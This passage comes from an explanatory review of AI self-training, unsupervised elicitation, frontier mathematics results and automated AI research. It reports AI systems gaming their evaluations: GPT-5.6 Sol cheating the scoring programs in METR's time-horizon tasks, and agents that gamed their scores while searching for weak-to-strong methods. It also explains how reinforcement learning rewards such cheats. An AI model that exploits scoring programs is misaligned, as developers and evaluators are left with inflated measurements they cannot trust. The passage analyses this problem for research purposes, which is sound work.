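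Wen and colleagues then trained one assistant with this reward model and another with a reward model based on human labels, using reinforcement learning for 250,000 episodes each. A third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored the results. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming. They suspect that the human labels were better in those two subjects, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

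These scores may partly reflect the third model's preferences. Wen and colleagues tested the two reward models more directly by measuring how often each chose the better response on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. The model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average. It also reached 66 percent on two difficult parts of the test, where most reward models did little better than guessing. When trained on only 512 human labels, it did worse than the unsupervised model.

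People still chose the three qualities the assistant should have and the situations it practised on. Wen and colleagues add that people would have to check that a model interprets such instructions as intended.

### Preferences the model can't guess

ICM can only find a pattern that the model already associates with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word, and asked the model which poem was better. The labels ICM found were no better than random guesses, because nothing in the model's training text connects good poetry with the sun.

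The sun preference is arbitrary, but developers also have preferences that a model can't guess. A company might want its assistant to refuse some requests that most people would consider harmless. A few labelled examples would give the model some evidence of such a preference, and easy-to-hard generalization relies on this kind of evidence.

### Learning from easy examples

Easy-to-hard generalization, as in the experiment with easy chess puzzles, means training a model only on examples that people can label reliably and then using it on harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how well this works by the supervision gap recovered:

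SGR = (score after easy examples − score with no examples) / (score after hard examples − score with no examples)

If a model gets 50 percent of hard questions right with no examples, 64 percent after easy examples and 70 percent after hard ones, the SGR is 70 percent.

For Llama-2-70B, the SGR was usually between 70 and 100 percent on four sets of science, mathematics and general knowledge questions. The easy examples were often just ten questions in the prompt. Examples in the right format but with trivial content gave different results, so Hase and colleagues argue that the model learned more than the format. They suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge that the model can apply at any level of difficulty.

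Easy examples can be better training data than hard ones if the hard ones are more likely to have wrong labels. In one test, training on easy questions with 10 percent of the labels wrong worked better than training on hard questions with 20 percent wrong.

The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On university-level science questions, the SGR was 74 percent with American eighth-grade examples (age 13 or 14) and 57 percent with third-grade examples (age 8 or 9). Even the hardest questions had known answers, and Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had seen them in training. They warn that the results may not apply to unsolved scientific questions.

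Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used easy examples to train a judge instead of a solver. They reasoned that checking a solution is usually easier than writing one, so a judge might handle harder problems better than a solver would. The judge learned from solutions, graded step by step, to problems from levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. It then scored attempts at levels 4 and 5.

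Using the judge to weight a majority vote over many attempts improved the results, and the improvement was larger on the harder problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5 percent of the problems across all five levels.

Using the judge as a reward for reinforcement learning helped less on hard problems. The table gives the best results for a seven-billion-parameter model first trained on MetaMath, a set of solutions written by ChatGPT.

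| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the judge | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Solutions to all levels, no reinforcement learning | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

The overall score beat both a model trained on solutions to problems of every level and an earlier record of 33.0 percent. But nearly all the improvement came from the easy problems, for which the model had correct answers. On the hard problems, the score rose by 1.1 points, or about three more problems solved. The voting results are therefore better evidence than the reinforcement learning results that the judge generalizes to hard problems.

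### What each approach assumes

CCS assumes truth is the most prominent difference between paired statements. ICM assumes that, among the labelings without contradictions, the correct one has the labels that are easiest to predict from one another. Weak-to-strong training uses unreliable labels on hard examples and assumes the student won't copy most of the mistakes. Easy-to-hard training needs people to label the easy examples correctly and the model to apply the same idea to hard ones.

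That last step can fail even if every label is right. If people answer all the easy questions correctly, the labels fit two rules, "say what is true" and "say what a person would believe". The rules give different answers only on the hard questions, which have no labels. More easy examples wouldn't help, because both rules fit those too. Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar difficulty for any unsupervised method, since a model may represent what various people or characters believe as clearly as it represents the truth.

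### Stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets are too convenient. They tend to have no feature more prominent than truth, as many true examples as false ones, and only questions with definite answers. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these conveniences and tested several methods on Llama 3.1 models. No method did reliably well on any of the three problems.

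In place of ICM, they used a loop that takes less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples with its earlier labels in the prompt. They cite *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, as evidence that this produces labels of similar accuracy. For easy-to-hard generalization, they trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They didn't test any method that fine-tunes the model.

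One experiment showed the model a right and a wrong solution to a word problem and added a prominent feature, a sentence saying that a professor favoured one of the two, picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, presumably because these features are less prominent.

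Another test used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt was about political leaning instead, the same methods labeled the statements by leaning.

For the second problem, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They made 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences safe, because a developer looking for rare attacks would have mostly safe examples. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 50 percent for guessing. No method that learned from these unbalanced examples exceeded 75 percent. The imbalance couldn't affect the probe trained on number comparisons, because it never used these examples.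 It reached 87 percent with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 67 percent with the eight-billion-parameter one.

CCS should struggle with unbalanced data because it subtracts each group's average from the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. If every training claim is correct, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false, so the subtraction should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. CCS did get worse on word problems when all the training solutions were correct. But it did as well as usual, or better, when they were all wrong, which this explanation doesn't account for.

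The third test mixed solutions to math word problems with political opinions that have no right answer. A good method would give the opinions scores near the middle and the solutions extreme scores. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the solutions. This share would be close to 100 percent for an ideal method and 50 percent for one equally confident about both. Every method stayed below 60 percent, including some that ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80 percent of the time.

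Canavan and colleagues then tried two remedies. One combined up to 256 probes, hoping that at least some tracked the truth. The other added easy labelled examples, either to the loss used to train each probe or to the method for weighting the probes. Some combinations did better on particular tests. On the political statements, for instance, all combinations tracked political leaning except those based on the directions of greatest variation. But no combination worked reliably across the tests.

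Some of the datasets are artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge. In the mixed test, some methods simply separated mathematics from politics. The researchers also made the tests easier by using correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true". A developer working on questions that nobody can answer would have no such labels, and a probe that had learned the professor's opinion could have as low a loss as one that had learned the truth.

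## What frontier systems show

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, but a proof checker can still accept or reject a proposed solution. Unlike experiments with hidden labels, open problems can therefore test whether a language model can do correct work that no person has done before.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them, and 652 were unsolved in August 2026. He chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting for a benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours, and has to submit a proof or disproof in Lean.

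The models have no internet access, but they can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. The checking program accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the original statement, so a model can't pass by changing the question. As with AlphaProof, people still have to check the translation of the statements into Lean. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), most of the statements came from a library that Google DeepMind maintains, and Bloom reviewed the ones an AI system had translated.

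A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. Two other OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more. The table covers all the attempts at the five solved problems, numbered as in Bloom's catalogue:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
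|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

More computation and repeated attempts helped Astra solve problems 1, 548 and 571 without further training. Every solution to these problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's budget would have cut those attempts short. All 172 of Astra's attempts at other problems failed, and the whole effort cost more than $220,000.

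Astra can't have memorised these solutions, because none existed when its training data was collected. It may have combined results from existing papers in a way that no one had tried. The score of 3 percent doesn't place Astra above or below the best mathematicians, since Epoch AI didn't test a human group under the same limits. All 68 problems were unsolved, so a mathematician with 72 hours for each would probably have solved very few, if any.

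Requiring a Lean proof may also hide some of a model's ability. An earlier OpenAI model solved a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof in ordinary language, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. The 18-page proof could cite a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

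### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one of those problems, the model succeeded on about 9 percent of them.

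Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, which would be about 156 results if each family has one main result. No program has checked the full arguments for the rest, and some of those arguments have already failed. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof.

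Mathematicians outside OpenAI have examined only part of the collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof.

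OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can run the model. Even if every proof is correct, what the results show about the model's own ability depends on how much help it had.

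A proof checker can't tell whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had instead found published papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Finding them was useful, but the model was retrieving human work.

The unreleased model's best-known result came a month before the manuscripts. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, with a Lean version, that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned little from its 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

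Human mathematicians were already close to a solution. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two of them, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denies this. If the proof relied on their unpublished ideas, it would be weaker evidence that the model can go beyond what people know.

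Even with these doubts, it would be hard to explain all of these results as imitation. Astra's Erdős solutions are the cleaner evidence, because an outside organisation chose the problems in advance and reported the failures. OpenAI's collection is much larger, and if most of the Lean-checked results prove to be new, no single mathematician could match that output in the same time. But many of the results may be unimportant, and the model apparently failed on most of the problems it tried.

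### What OpenAI disclosed about training

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation per result, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. It also mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning and statistics on the problems attempted. The announcement doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the model or what it rewarded. In September OpenAI had said that an internal model resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. That statement doesn't identify the source of the training signal either.

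OpenAI may well have trained the model on its own checked attempts, as the developers of AlphaProof and R1-Zero did. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that learned mostly from new human solutions, or one that gained more from its size and from longer reasoning on each problem.

### Persuasion

Persuasion has no equivalent of a proof checker, but researchers can measure what people do afterwards. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published a preprint called *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

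The debate champions and canvassers are much stronger opponents than the five annotators hired online for the blog post test. Debate champions are used to winning over judges in a formal contest, which may differ from changing a stranger's mind, so the canvassers are probably the better comparison for donations. Donations can also be measured directly, without relying on an expert or another language model to judge which message sounds more convincing.

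The comparison shows who persuades better at these tasks, but it can't show how a model learned to persuade. It might have learned from human writing, from people's ratings of its answers or from records of which messages worked. Only the last would be an external check on persuasion, and it would check nothing else. If a false appeal and a true one raised the same amount of money, training on donations would reward them equally.

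### When models exploit the score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimates in June 2026 ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't regard these figures as robust, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

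Cheating can have such a large effect because the time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50 percent. Suppose a model honestly completes 40 percent of 16-hour tasks and passes another 30 percent by exploiting the scoring program. Counting the cheating as success gives a success rate of 70 percent and a time horizon longer than 16 hours. Counting it as failure gives a success rate of 40 percent and a time horizon shorter than 16 hours.

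Researchers evaluating a model can read its attempts and decide how to count them, but a training algorithm acts on the score immediately. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task and eight pass, two honestly and six by cheating. Under the formula used for R1-Zero, all eight get the same advantage of 1.00, so training makes both kinds of attempt more likely, even though three-quarters of the attempts it reinforces are cheats. Scores will then rise even if the model gets no better at the task, both in training and in any evaluation that uses the same scoring program.

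Epoch AI's setup for the Erdős problems reduces this risk. The model works in one isolated environment, and the checking program runs in another with its own clean copy of Lean. The model could still exploit a bug in Lean or in the checking program, but that is much harder than satisfying a few weak tests. Few tasks outside mathematics have a check this strict.

### AI systems doing AI research

People also use "self-improvement" for AI systems that help build their successors. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

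Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. If those ratings overstate Claude's contribution, the second figure is too high. The share of code also doesn't measure the share of progress, since a hundred lines of routine code may matter less than one good decision about what to try.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

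If Claude fixes a bug that had been wasting a tenth of a training run's computation, the next model may be better, even if people wrote every label it learned from. Conversely, R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, but DeepSeek's researchers designed the training. Automated AI development and self-training overlap when AI agents write the practice problems, choose the training method or build the program that scores the answers. The agents that searched for weak-to-strong methods also gamed their scores. A flaw in a scoring program written by one model could affect the next model's training.

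### Separating the causes

A new frontier model may differ from the previous one in size, human-written training text, practice tasks, external checks and the amount of data it generated for itself, so an improvement alone can't show how much each contributed. These factors may also interact. A larger model solves more hard problems, which gives it more correct attempts to learn from, so part of the benefit of self-training may depend on size.

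To separate the causes, a developer would have to train several versions of the same model, changing one ingredient at a time. Leaving out each of the five ingredients in turn takes five extra training runs, and testing every combination takes 32 in all. Few developers would pay for that at the largest scale, and they rarely publish even one such comparison for a frontier model. They can run them on small models, but the results may not carry over, as with the Bayesian method that made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

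The time a model spends on each problem also complicates comparisons of training methods. OpenAI's model used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, and Astra solved more Erdős problems when it had a larger budget. A fair comparison would also need to give each version the same amount of computation during testing.

Anthropic made this kind of comparison between two Claude-based assistants, one of them trained without human labels. But the two differed only in the labels used for the reward model, and both started from the same pretrained model.
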